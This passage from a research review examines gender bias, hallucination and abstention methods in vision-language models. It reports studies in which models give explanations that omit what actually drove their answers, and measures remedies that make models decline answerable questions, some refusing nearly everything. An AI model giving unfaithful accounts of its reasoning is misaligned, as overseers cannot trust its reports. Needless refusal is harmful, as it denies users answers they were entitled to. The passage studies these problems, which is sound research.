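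Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, reached a different result by replacing activations one layer at a time. They switched the gender in questions such as "Is there a female nurse in the photo?" and found that the language layers usually had the largest effect on the answer. This is unsurprising because they changed the question, not the picture. The size of a layer's effect also poorly predicted where an intervention would reduce bias (a correlation of 0.33). Neither study establishes where the bias begins.

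### Can frequencies in the data explain the default?

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label about 200 million people in a large collection of web images. It labelled 42% as men and 35% as women, with most of the rest unclear, so men made up about 55% of those with a clear gender. A model that ignored the occupation and always gave the most frequent gender would call everyone male. The second account could therefore explain the single default, if applied to people in general instead of to hairdressers.

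But models don't ignore occupations altogether. For over 2,000 words such as "sailor", Girrbach and colleagues calculated the share of women in images whose captions contained the word. This share explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the gender associations of CLIP, the image-text model, and about 64% for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. A correlation like this can be high even if a model leans towards men for every word. In the forced-choice results, the share of "female" answers across the 15 occupations rose with the share of women in the job (a correlation of 0.56) but was usually far too low.

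Image generators follow occupational gender stereotypes more closely. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, they drew men in 93.0% of images for male-dominated jobs and 22.5% for female-dominated ones. The prompts for these images name the job. Qwen2-VL's female association also grew when the model was given only the job's name. Models may therefore apply an occupational stereotype more readily when a prompt contains the word "florist" than when an image shows someone arranging flowers.

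Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that frequencies can explain the male default, because it also appears for occupations that aren't always mostly male in the data. But the more relevant frequency is how often captions call a person "man" when the picture doesn't show their gender. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) reported that the COCO captions didn't always use neutral words for such people, and that models trained on them avoided neutral words too. If annotators mostly wrote "man" in these cases, frequencies could explain the male default after all, but none of these studies counted how often annotators did so.

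Two other findings suggest that models treat men as the generic person. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes earlier work in which CLIP applied the label "person" more readily to white and male faces. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) found that abstract words have slightly more male associations than concrete ones. Online images for abstract concepts also show people more often, and those people are more often men. A faceless figure might count as an abstract person, but the link between gender and abstraction in text is weak (an average correlation of 0.17, or about 3% of the variation). A VLM also labelled the people in the images, so it could have overcounted men if it labels people as male by default.

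### Do a model's stated reasons reveal the cause?

Asking a model to explain its guess may not help to choose between the accounts, because the explanation can leave out what produced the answer. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to explain its guesses, it justified calling a construction worker male by pointing to the high-visibility jacket and the drill. For a florist, it wrote that flower shops are "typically associated with women" but that the job is "not gender-specific", and then answered "male". That explanation supports leaving the gender open and gives no reason for choosing "male", so it omits whatever led to the answer.

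*How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (Desai, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) tested whether models guess differently when they explain their guesses. Five open models looked at 420 cropped faces, 30 from each of 14 combinations of race and gender, and chose an occupation for each face from a list of 32 options that included "Criminal". The prompt told the models to choose "despite the limited context".

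The models chose "Homemaker" and "Social Worker" more often for women, and "Criminal" and "Business Owner" more often for men, whether or not they were asked to explain their answers. When they were asked, "Criminal" answers fell from eight to five, but a difference of three in 2,100 guesses could easily be chance. "Social Worker" answers became more concentrated in some groups.

The models also cited the same evidence for different conclusions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B cited a smile as a reason to call a man an engineer and a woman a homemaker. A smile can't explain why the answers differed, but gender could. Desai and colleagues suspect that the models produce such reasons to fit answers that other cues have already determined. But the two photographs also differed in other ways, so this one pair can't prove that gender was the cause.

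A larger test used photographs of celebrities, among whom blond hair is more common in women. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) compared models' accuracy on people who fit this pattern with their accuracy on blond men and non-blond women. Many explanations from models with a significant gap mentioned the person's gender, but none gave it as a reason for the hair colour. In a similar test with birds, the explanations often gave the background as a reason, such as water behind a bird the model called a waterbird.

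The researchers suggest that models cite a cue when it sounds like reasonable evidence. If so, their explanations will reveal least about social stereotypes, which seldom sound reasonable when stated openly. One weakness of the hair test is that short blond hair may simply be harder to recognise. When the team controlled the cues, models trained to reason through reinforcement learning mentioned them more often than other models did, but mentioned visual cues less often than written ones.

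Researchers can also test whether a cue mattered by removing it. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) had VLMs infer personal traits from 508 everyday videos and estimate how much each object contributed. They then removed objects from the videos and measured the change in accuracy. The estimated and measured contributions correlated at 0.71 for gender, 0.35 for occupation and 0.17 (not significant) for location. For location, the models estimated the contribution of mobile phones at 92.9%, yet accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points when the phones were removed.

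The good correlation for gender should be interpreted cautiously. Removing the person lowered accuracy on gender by only five points, so most correct guesses probably came from the surroundings or a default. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of a cue's influence, because it stays the same when a cue changes one wrong answer into another.

Newer models also misjudge what their answers depend on. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, a plot summary and a poster for each of 300 films and asked for the genres. For 48.8% of the films, the models' explanations implied that the summary alone would have led to the same answer but the poster alone would not. When the models received the summary and the poster separately, this was true of only 25.5%. The test doesn't involve stereotypes, and it counts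 any change in the list of genres as a different answer, which makes a match harder to achieve. But the results give little reason to expect that a better model will correctly report why it called a florist male.

### What hallucination and bias have in common

Models invent a gender in much the same way as they invent an object. The image doesn't settle some detail, the prompt asks for it, and the model supplies a value it learned in training. Three of the four models seldom mentioned gender until the prompt demanded it, so the pressure to answer matters here too. This may also explain why the invented scans in the study by Asadi and colleagues leaned towards disease. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* gives a formula in which a likely image replaces the missing one, and this would cover both cases.

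This explains why the model gives an answer, but not which answer it gives. When Vo and colleagues altered pictures of animals, the models tended to give the usual number of legs for the animal they recognised. If they filled in gender in the same way, they would call hairdressers women. Instead, they gave most hairdressers the gender that is more common for people in general, while nurses and makeup artists more often got the gender that is typical of their occupation. The results are therefore compatible with a shared tendency to fill gaps with likely content, but that tendency doesn't predict whether the model will choose what is typical of the occupation or of people in general.

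A test that measures only occupational stereotypes can miss this kind of bias. The usual bias score would count calling a hairdresser male as anti-stereotyped. With equal numbers of firefighters and hairdressers, the four models' average score would be only about 0.09, even though they called nearly everyone male.

Bias can also remain when the model doesn't invent the missing detail. In a preliminary test, Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of the faceless figures with those of people whose gender was visible. For florists and preschool teachers, 70% to 80% of the closest matches were women. The women in the comparison pictures worked indoors and the men outdoors, so the matches may partly reflect the setting. If the association is real, an image search that uses these representations could favour women for some jobs without stating anyone's gender.

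## What reduces unwarranted answers, and what does it cost?

A remedy for unwarranted answers is only useful if it preserves most correct answers. Researchers have added missing evidence to the training data, made models decide whether to answer before they write, altered hidden states, and rewarded accurate descriptions. Most of these methods greatly reduce the error they target. Their side effects are harder to compare, because many of the studies don't separately report how often models decline to answer answerable questions.

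### Training on blank and wrong images

TIDE, the method from *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, adds the cases that ordinary training leaves out. It starts with an already trained VLM and has two stages.

The first stage trains only the connector, which learns to match a question with its image. The software compares each question with five candidates, one of which is the correct image. With *s*₀ for the correct image's score and *s*₁ to *s*₄ for the others, the loss is

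−log [exp(s₀) / (exp(s₀) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₄))].

If all five scores are equal, the loss is log 5, or about 1.61. The loss falls as the correct image's score rises above the rest.

The second stage trains a small set of weights added to the language model and doesn't change the connector. Each of 3,000 questions appears four times: with its correct image, with a black image, with a wrong image from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) and with an image from a different field. The model is trained to give the ordinary answer for the correct image and, for the other three, a sentence declining to answer because the image is blank or doesn't show what the question asks about.

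The researchers applied this recipe to ten open models, some with several random seeds, for a total of 15 training runs, and tested the models on 1,000 new questions. The models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the blank and wrong images before training, and for 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. GPT-5.5 judged each answer against a caption of the image. Human annotators agreed with only about 60% of the mirages it reported, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

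The improvement depended on the type of image. The table shows the averages over four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image supplied | Mirages before | Mirages after |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from a different field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |

A model can recognise a black image without reading the question, but to reject the wrong chest X-ray, it has to notice that the details don't match the question. TIDE prevented only about a third of those mirages. This is also the error users are least likely to catch.

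However, false abstention rose from 2.6% to 14.8% on average. It ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs, which differed only in their random seed, and was highest in the runs with the fewest mirages. Two runs with InternVL3-8B differed even more, at 6.2% and 44.3%.

Much of this variation seems to come from differences in the runs' thresholds for declining to answer, which developers can adjust after training. In one run, adding a constant to the score of the token that begins a refusal cut false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a mirage rate of 10.3%. The mirage rates of two runs differed by 8.1 percentage points at first, but by at most 2.7 once the researchers matched the runs' false abstention rates.

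### Why ordinary refusal examples did not help

The researchers retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different examples to find out which ones mattered. These tests used only the second stage of TIDE.

| Training examples | Mirages | False abstention | Accuracy with correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Correct images only | 96.4% | 0% | 56.2% |
| Correct and blank images | 61.1% | 0% | 59.0% |
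| Correct images and both kinds of wrong image | 12.8% | 26.4% | 47.2% |
| All four kinds of image | 6.1% | 22.2% | 51.8% |
| Same, with the wrong images chosen at random | 5.8% | 24.0% | 48.4% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% | 56.8% |
| LRV-Instruction | 73.9% | 1.4% | 54.0% |

The second-to-last row tests generic refusals. The training examples used the same refusal sentence, but always paired a valid image with a question that didn't fit the image. The resulting model produced more mirages than the original, and two further seeds gave similar results. LRV-Instruction, a 2023 dataset whose answers correct false premises, didn't help either.

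A likely reason is that a model can learn to recognise unsuitable questions from their wording. TIDE keeps the question the same and changes only the image, so the wording can't indicate when to decline. The test contained only blank and wrong images, so it doesn't show that generic refusals are useless, or that TIDE helps with false premises about a valid image. TIDE barely changed the score on HallusionBench, a separate test of whether answers depend on the image (56.2% before, 56.7% after).

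The evidence for TIDE's first stage is weaker. Used alone on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it raised the mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. The second stage alone gave a mirage rate of 6.1% and a false abstention rate of 22.2%, while one run of both stages gave 6.0% and 29.2%. The paper proves that a related contrast rules out models that ignore the image, but the proof doesn't cover the version used in the main experiments. Training a model with the version in the proof left the mirage rate near its original level.

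The full recipe's effect was fairly robust. An instruction to answer directly, which had doubled the original model's mirage rate, raised the trained model's rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%. That is encouraging, given how badly strict format rules affected GPT-5.2. When the researchers left one of the ten fields out of the second-stage training, the mirage rate on the omitted field averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% when they trained on all ten. TIDE also lowered the rate of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL from 28.1% to 10.1%.

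### Deciding before answering

He and Chen found that a model's hidden states often separated answerable from unanswerable questions even when its answers didn't. Their method, Rep2Act, makes the model first write A for answerable or U for unanswerable, then give an explanation and a final response that both depend on that letter.

Ordinary training on responses in this format teaches the model to predict the letter and the text after it. Rep2Act also trains a small classifier to make the same decision from the hidden states, and adds two losses. The first requires a clear decision. If *v*_A and *v*_U are the model's scores for the two letters, and *s* is 1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one, this loss is

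max(0, γ − s(v_A − v_U)).

It reaches zero only when the correct letter's score is higher by at least γ, a margin that the developer chooses.

The second loss trains the model to base its text on its decision. It compares the probability of the correct explanation and response after the correct letter with their probability after the wrong letter, and penalizes the model unless the first is sufficiently higher.

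When someone asks a question, the software averages the probabilities from the classifier and from the letter scores, inserts the more probable letter and lets the model continue.

On the VAD-R test questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly chose whether to answer or abstain 56.67% of the time before this training and 86.33% afterwards. The 7B version improved from 59.33% to 88.67%. The 3B model reached 73.00% when trained without the two added losses, and about 78% with either one alone. With only the first loss, 11% of the responses contradicted the letter, compared with fewer than 1% with both losses.

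Training also made the 3B model abstain on some answerable questions. The original model attempted all 150 answerable questions in the test. In the published results, the trained model wrongly chose whether to answer or abstain on 41 of 300 questions, and its precision and recall, averaged over the two kinds of question, were both 86.33%. Those averages match only if the errors were split almost evenly, with 20 or 21 needless abstentions. False abstention therefore rose from zero to about 14%, while abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, rose from 13% to about 86%.

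False abstention is probably less common on easier questions. On POPE and two general VQA tests, the trained models lost at most 0.64 percentage points of accuracy. Frequent false abstention would have lowered their accuracy much more, though the short answers these tests call for may have discouraged abstention.

A model can be right not to answer a question but give the wrong reason. Someone told that a label is missing when it is only blurred may then photograph something else instead of retaking the picture. He and Chen compared Rep2Act with LVLM-LP, which inserts a fixed refusal when a classifier marks a question as unanswerable and lets the untrained model explain why. With the 3B model, LVLM-LP correctly decided whether to answer 81.33% of the time, but only 26.00% of its responses contained a correct answer or a valid reason for abstaining, compared with 30.00% for the original model.

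Rep2Act's largest weakness is that it transfers poorly to other benchmarks. The 3B model's share of correct decisions rose only from 53.27% to 56.84% on TUBench and from 50.64% to 55.38% on UNK-VQA, where guessing would get about half right. Under TUBench's scoring, its F1 of 53.3% was slightly higher than GPT-4o's, but calling every question unanswerable would score higher than both. Like He and Chen's first-word classifier, the model seems to have mainly learned the gaps common in VAD-R.

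### Steering features linked to abstention

Other researchers change the hidden states and leave the model's weights alone. Adding a single direction, as Pramono and colleagues did for abstention and AmbiSteer does for ambiguity, can affect much else in the model. A sparse autoencoder offers a finer division. This separate network learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them:

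h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the features' directions, the *a* values show how active each feature is, and *b* is a constant. Because most *a* values are zero, researchers can often work out what an individual feature responds to.

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used an existing autoencoder for LLaVA-1.6 7B. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with an "Unanswerable" option and kept the cases it got right. They then picked three features that were more active when the model chose "Unanswerable" and three that were more active when it chose an answer. While the model processes a new question, their method adds the directions of the first three features to its hidden states and subtracts those of the other three. To avoid making the model reject answerable questions, the method does this more strongly when the "Unanswerable" features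 are already active.

The table shows the results on the multiple-choice version of UNK-VQA. "Correct answers" refers to the answerable questions and "abstentions" to the unanswerable ones.

| Method | Correct answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Rejecting answers with low probability | 31.1% | 44.8% |
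| Raising the score of "Unanswerable" | 31.2% | 43.3% |
| Steering without the autoencoder | 33.1% | 45.2% |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% |

Dr. No and two other methods each kept about 31% of answers correct, but Dr. No abstained on 5.5 to 7 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions, a real but small advantage. Steering without the autoencoder did almost as well overall, with fewer abstentions and more correct answers, so the sparse features contributed little. Instructing the model to abstain made it reject nearly everything.

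Dr. No's performance relative to other methods on MM-UPD's pairs of original and altered questions depended on what was wrong with the altered one. When the image came from another question, the paired score rose from 53.4% to 57.6%, the best of any method tested. When the correct option was missing, it rose from 24.6% to 30.2%, below the 41.3% from rejecting low-probability answers and the 37.7% from the plain instruction. Hasanov and colleagues had included missing options among their training cases, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the weakness. They suggest that the image and question still imply an answer in these cases, so the model has to check the list of options for it.

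### Rewarding accurate descriptions

A model that describes a photograph rarely needs to refuse, but it does need to leave out details that aren't visible. In this task, the equivalent of false abstention is omitting something that is visible. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, HalTrapper and the changed end-of-sequence loss both reduce invented objects with little or no loss of real ones. Two methods from 2026 change what the model learns to prefer.

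Nguyen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train InstructBLIP on a score calculated from its own captions. The first score they tried was 1 − CHAIR-I, the share of mentioned objects that are in the photograph. Training on it raised that share from 72.9% to 93.7%, but largely by making the captions say very little. They mentioned only 20.6% of the labelled objects, down from 71.3%.

The team therefore rewarded both accuracy and coverage:

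score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of mentioned objects that are present, and recall is the share of present objects that the caption mentions. Suppose a photograph has ten labelled objects. A caption that names two of them and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, which gives an F1 score of 0.33. A caption that names eight objects, seven of them real, has a precision of 0.875 and a recall of 0.7, which gives an F1 score of 0.78. The first reward favours the shorter caption, and the second favours the fuller one.

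A penalty for moving too far from the original model's word probabilities keeps the captions fluent. The team trained only 20 vectors placed before the user's request and a small component that estimates future rewards during training.

With this reward, CHAIR-S fell from 59.1% to 17.8% and CHAIR-I from 25.8% to 6.8%. Coverage of labelled objects hardly changed, at 70.2%, even though captions shrank from 110 tokens to 81. Handwritten prompts against hallucination were less effective, lowering CHAIR-S only to 45.1% and reducing coverage to 63.1%.

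These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit because the reward used the same COCO labels as the test. When an object detector replaced the labels during training, CHAIR-S was 22.3%. On Visual Genome, where the test covers more than COCO's 80 object types, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 72.0% but was still 43.0%. The reward also doesn't cover actions and relations. One of the improved captions describes zebras "standing on top of each other", which would earn the same reward whether or not it was true. Each model was trained only once.

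Liang and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to choose the preferred answer in each pair for DPO, instead of asking a judge that may favour hedged wording. They divide its features into three groups. Some can respond only to image tokens, some only to words, and some to both. Phrases such as "appears to be" mostly activate the word-only features, which the score ignores:

grounding score = shared features active for both the image and the answer ÷ shared features active for the answer

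If an answer activates 40 shared features and the image activates 30 of those, the score is 0.75. If the answer also mentions a bottle that isn't in the image, and this adds five features of which the image also activates only one, the score falls to 31/45, or 0.69.

The table compares this method with GPT-4V's ratings. Coverage is the share of annotated objects that the model mentions on another benchmark, AMBER.

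| Preferred answers chosen by | LLaVA-1.5 7B: CHAIR-S | LLaVA-1.5 7B: coverage | InternVL3-8B: CHAIR-S | InternVL3-8B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 60.8% | 51.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4V | 52.0% | 54.3% | 38.0% | 71.2% |
| Grounding score | 29.0% | 48.0% | 29.8% | 72.5% |
| Grounding score, model's own answers | 33.4% | 51.0% | 27.4% | 71.1% |

Like Nguyen's first reward, the grounding score doesn't penalise omissions. That probably explains why LLaVA's coverage fell when the training pairs came from 12 other VLMs, whose answers varied widely in length. Pairs of LLaVA's own answers were closer in length, and training on those kept nearly all of the coverage. The evaluation deals mainly with objects, so it is unclear how well the method prevents wrong colours or relations.

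Neither method trains a model to abstain, so a model that has learned to leave the bottle out of a caption may still name the bottle's colour when asked.

### Reducing social bias

Most debiasing methods try to stop a model from favouring one group, not from answering without evidence.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, showed 22 open models photographs of people and asked about personality traits, skills and suitability for occupations. The photographs didn't contain enough information to answer these questions. The models could choose "yes", "no" or "unsure", but they chose "unsure" for only 9% to 31% of the prompts, depending on the model family. The researchers counted a trait, skill or occupation as biased if the average probability of "yes" differed significantly between photographs of women and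 men.

They then tried several remedies on five of the models, most of them trained with the loss

|p(yes) − 0.5| + |p(no) − 0.5|.

This loss is zero when the model is evenly split between "yes" and "no". It doesn't reward "unsure", because the models initially gave that option so little probability. The table shows the average share of items that remained biased and the change in two general benchmark scores.

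| Method | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 48% | 56% | | |
| Written instruction not to judge by appearance | 80% | 40% | 41% | −11% | −3% |
| Learned prompt | 14% | 2% | 15% | −59% | −57% |
| Removing 10% of the language model's units | 54% | 40% | 33% | −35% | −17% |
| Training all of the language model's layers | 38% | 18% | 29% | −24% | −17% |
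| Training a small set of added weights | 56% | 22% | 38% | −10% | −14% |

The learned prompt reduced bias the most, but it also removed more than half of the models' general ability. A model that can barely follow a question has little opportunity to treat men and women differently, so its low bias score is weak evidence of fairness. Training the added weights gave the best balance, on average, between reducing bias and preserving ability. However, both forms of training increased bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which had been the least biased of the five models.

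Even if this loss worked perfectly, the model would still have no basis for saying whether a stranger is arrogant. It would only say "yes" equally often for women and men.

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DebiasLens, a method that suppresses "social neurons". To find them, it trains a sparse autoencoder on faces and looks for features that are active for nearly every image of one group, such as women, but not for the other groups. It sets those features to zero, rebuilds the image representation and mixes the result with the original. In InternVL2-8B, this reduced the differences between answers about women and men by 40% to 50%, but lowered average general performance by 4 to 10 points.

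The effect on benchmark performance depends on how much of the rebuilt representation is mixed in. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a mixture with 60% of the rebuilt representation lowered the share of biased items from 62% to 50% without lowering the MME score. Using only the rebuilt representation lowered the biased share to 41% but also reduced the MME score by a fifth.

Suppressing the gender features probably doesn't cause most of the drop in gender imbalance. In a check on CLIP's image encoder, the researchers measured how far image search results departed from an equal balance of women and men. The imbalance was 18.8 at the start, 13.9 after they suppressed the gender features and 14.1 after they suppressed random ones. Passing the image through the autoencoder therefore accounts for nearly all of the reduction. The same check gave stronger evidence that suppressing the age and race features has an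 effect.

DebiasLens also slightly improved abstention. On questions where "cannot be determined" was the right answer, InternVL2-8B's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.7% for gender and from 43.1% to 47.5% for age. Even with some information about a person's age hidden, the model still answered more than half of the age questions it should have declined.

A newer method steers a model's hidden states to produce versions of the same input that reflect different social groups. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) reports that this method reduced occupational gender bias by 61% and racial stereotyping by 48% on average. Reductions in visible bias need careful interpretation, because Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that models that gave gender-neutral descriptions still mostly answered "male" when they had to guess.

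### Which remedy keeps the most correct answers?

The TIDE study provides the best comparison at similar rates of false abstention. It used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to compare TIDE with two detectors that block the original model's answer when the image does not seem to fit the question. One detector used SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. The other was a probe of the VLM's hidden states.

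| Method | Mirages | False abstention | Correct answers with valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIDE | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |
| SigLIP detector | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| Hidden-state probe | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |

The original model answered 55.2% correctly, so all three methods lost a substantial share of its correct answers, though TIDE lost the least. Prompting led to more false abstention. With an instruction to abstain, the mirage rate was 7.0% and the false abstention rate was 38.0%. When the model was first asked whether the image supported the question, the mirage rate was 0.8% and the false abstention rate was 71.4%.

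TIDE leads because it gave the model practice on questions from the same ten fields, while a detector can only discard answers. With TIDE, the model correctly answered about 64% of the questions it attempted, compared with 56% for the original model. Giving the original model the same practice before adding a detector might narrow the gap.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B also produced the fewest mirages of the ten models before training, which helps a detector. At matched rates of false abstention, TIDE had clearly fewer mirages than the SigLIP detector in nine of 13 training runs and clearly more in one.

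Rep2Act, Dr. No and the captioning methods have not been compared on a shared test. Most have also been tried only on small open models. He and Chen used models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Hasanov's image results come mainly from one 7-billion model. Liang's team used models of up to 13 billion, and Nguyen's main results are for a version of InstructBLIP built on a 7-billion language model. Girrbach's and An's teams ran their debiasing experiments on models of 7 to 13 billion. The exception is TIDE's test on an open 72-billion model.

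Whether a given amount of false abstention is acceptable depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. Let *u* be the share of questions that are unanswerable, *r* the gain in abstention recall and *f* the rise in false abstention. If an unwarranted answer is *w* times as bad as a needless abstention, the remedy is worthwhile when

u × r × w > (1 − u) × f.

In the two-week study of blind and low-vision people, about 12% of the follow-up questions were unanswerable. If Rep2Act performed as it did on VAD-R, then for every 1,000 follow-up questions it would prevent about 88 unwarranted answers and cause about 120 needless abstentions. That would be worthwhile if an unwarranted answer is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a needless abstention.

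Missing and mismatched images are probably much rarer. Suppose they make up 1% of requests, in the same mixture as in the TIDE test. At Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average rates, TIDE would prevent three to four mirages per 1,000 requests and add about 120 needless abstentions. For TIDE to be worthwhile, a mirage would have to be about 34 times as bad as a needless abstention. An invented diagnosis could easily be that bad, but an invented description of a holiday photograph would not, so a developer might choose a much higher threshold for declining in a general chat app than in a medical one.
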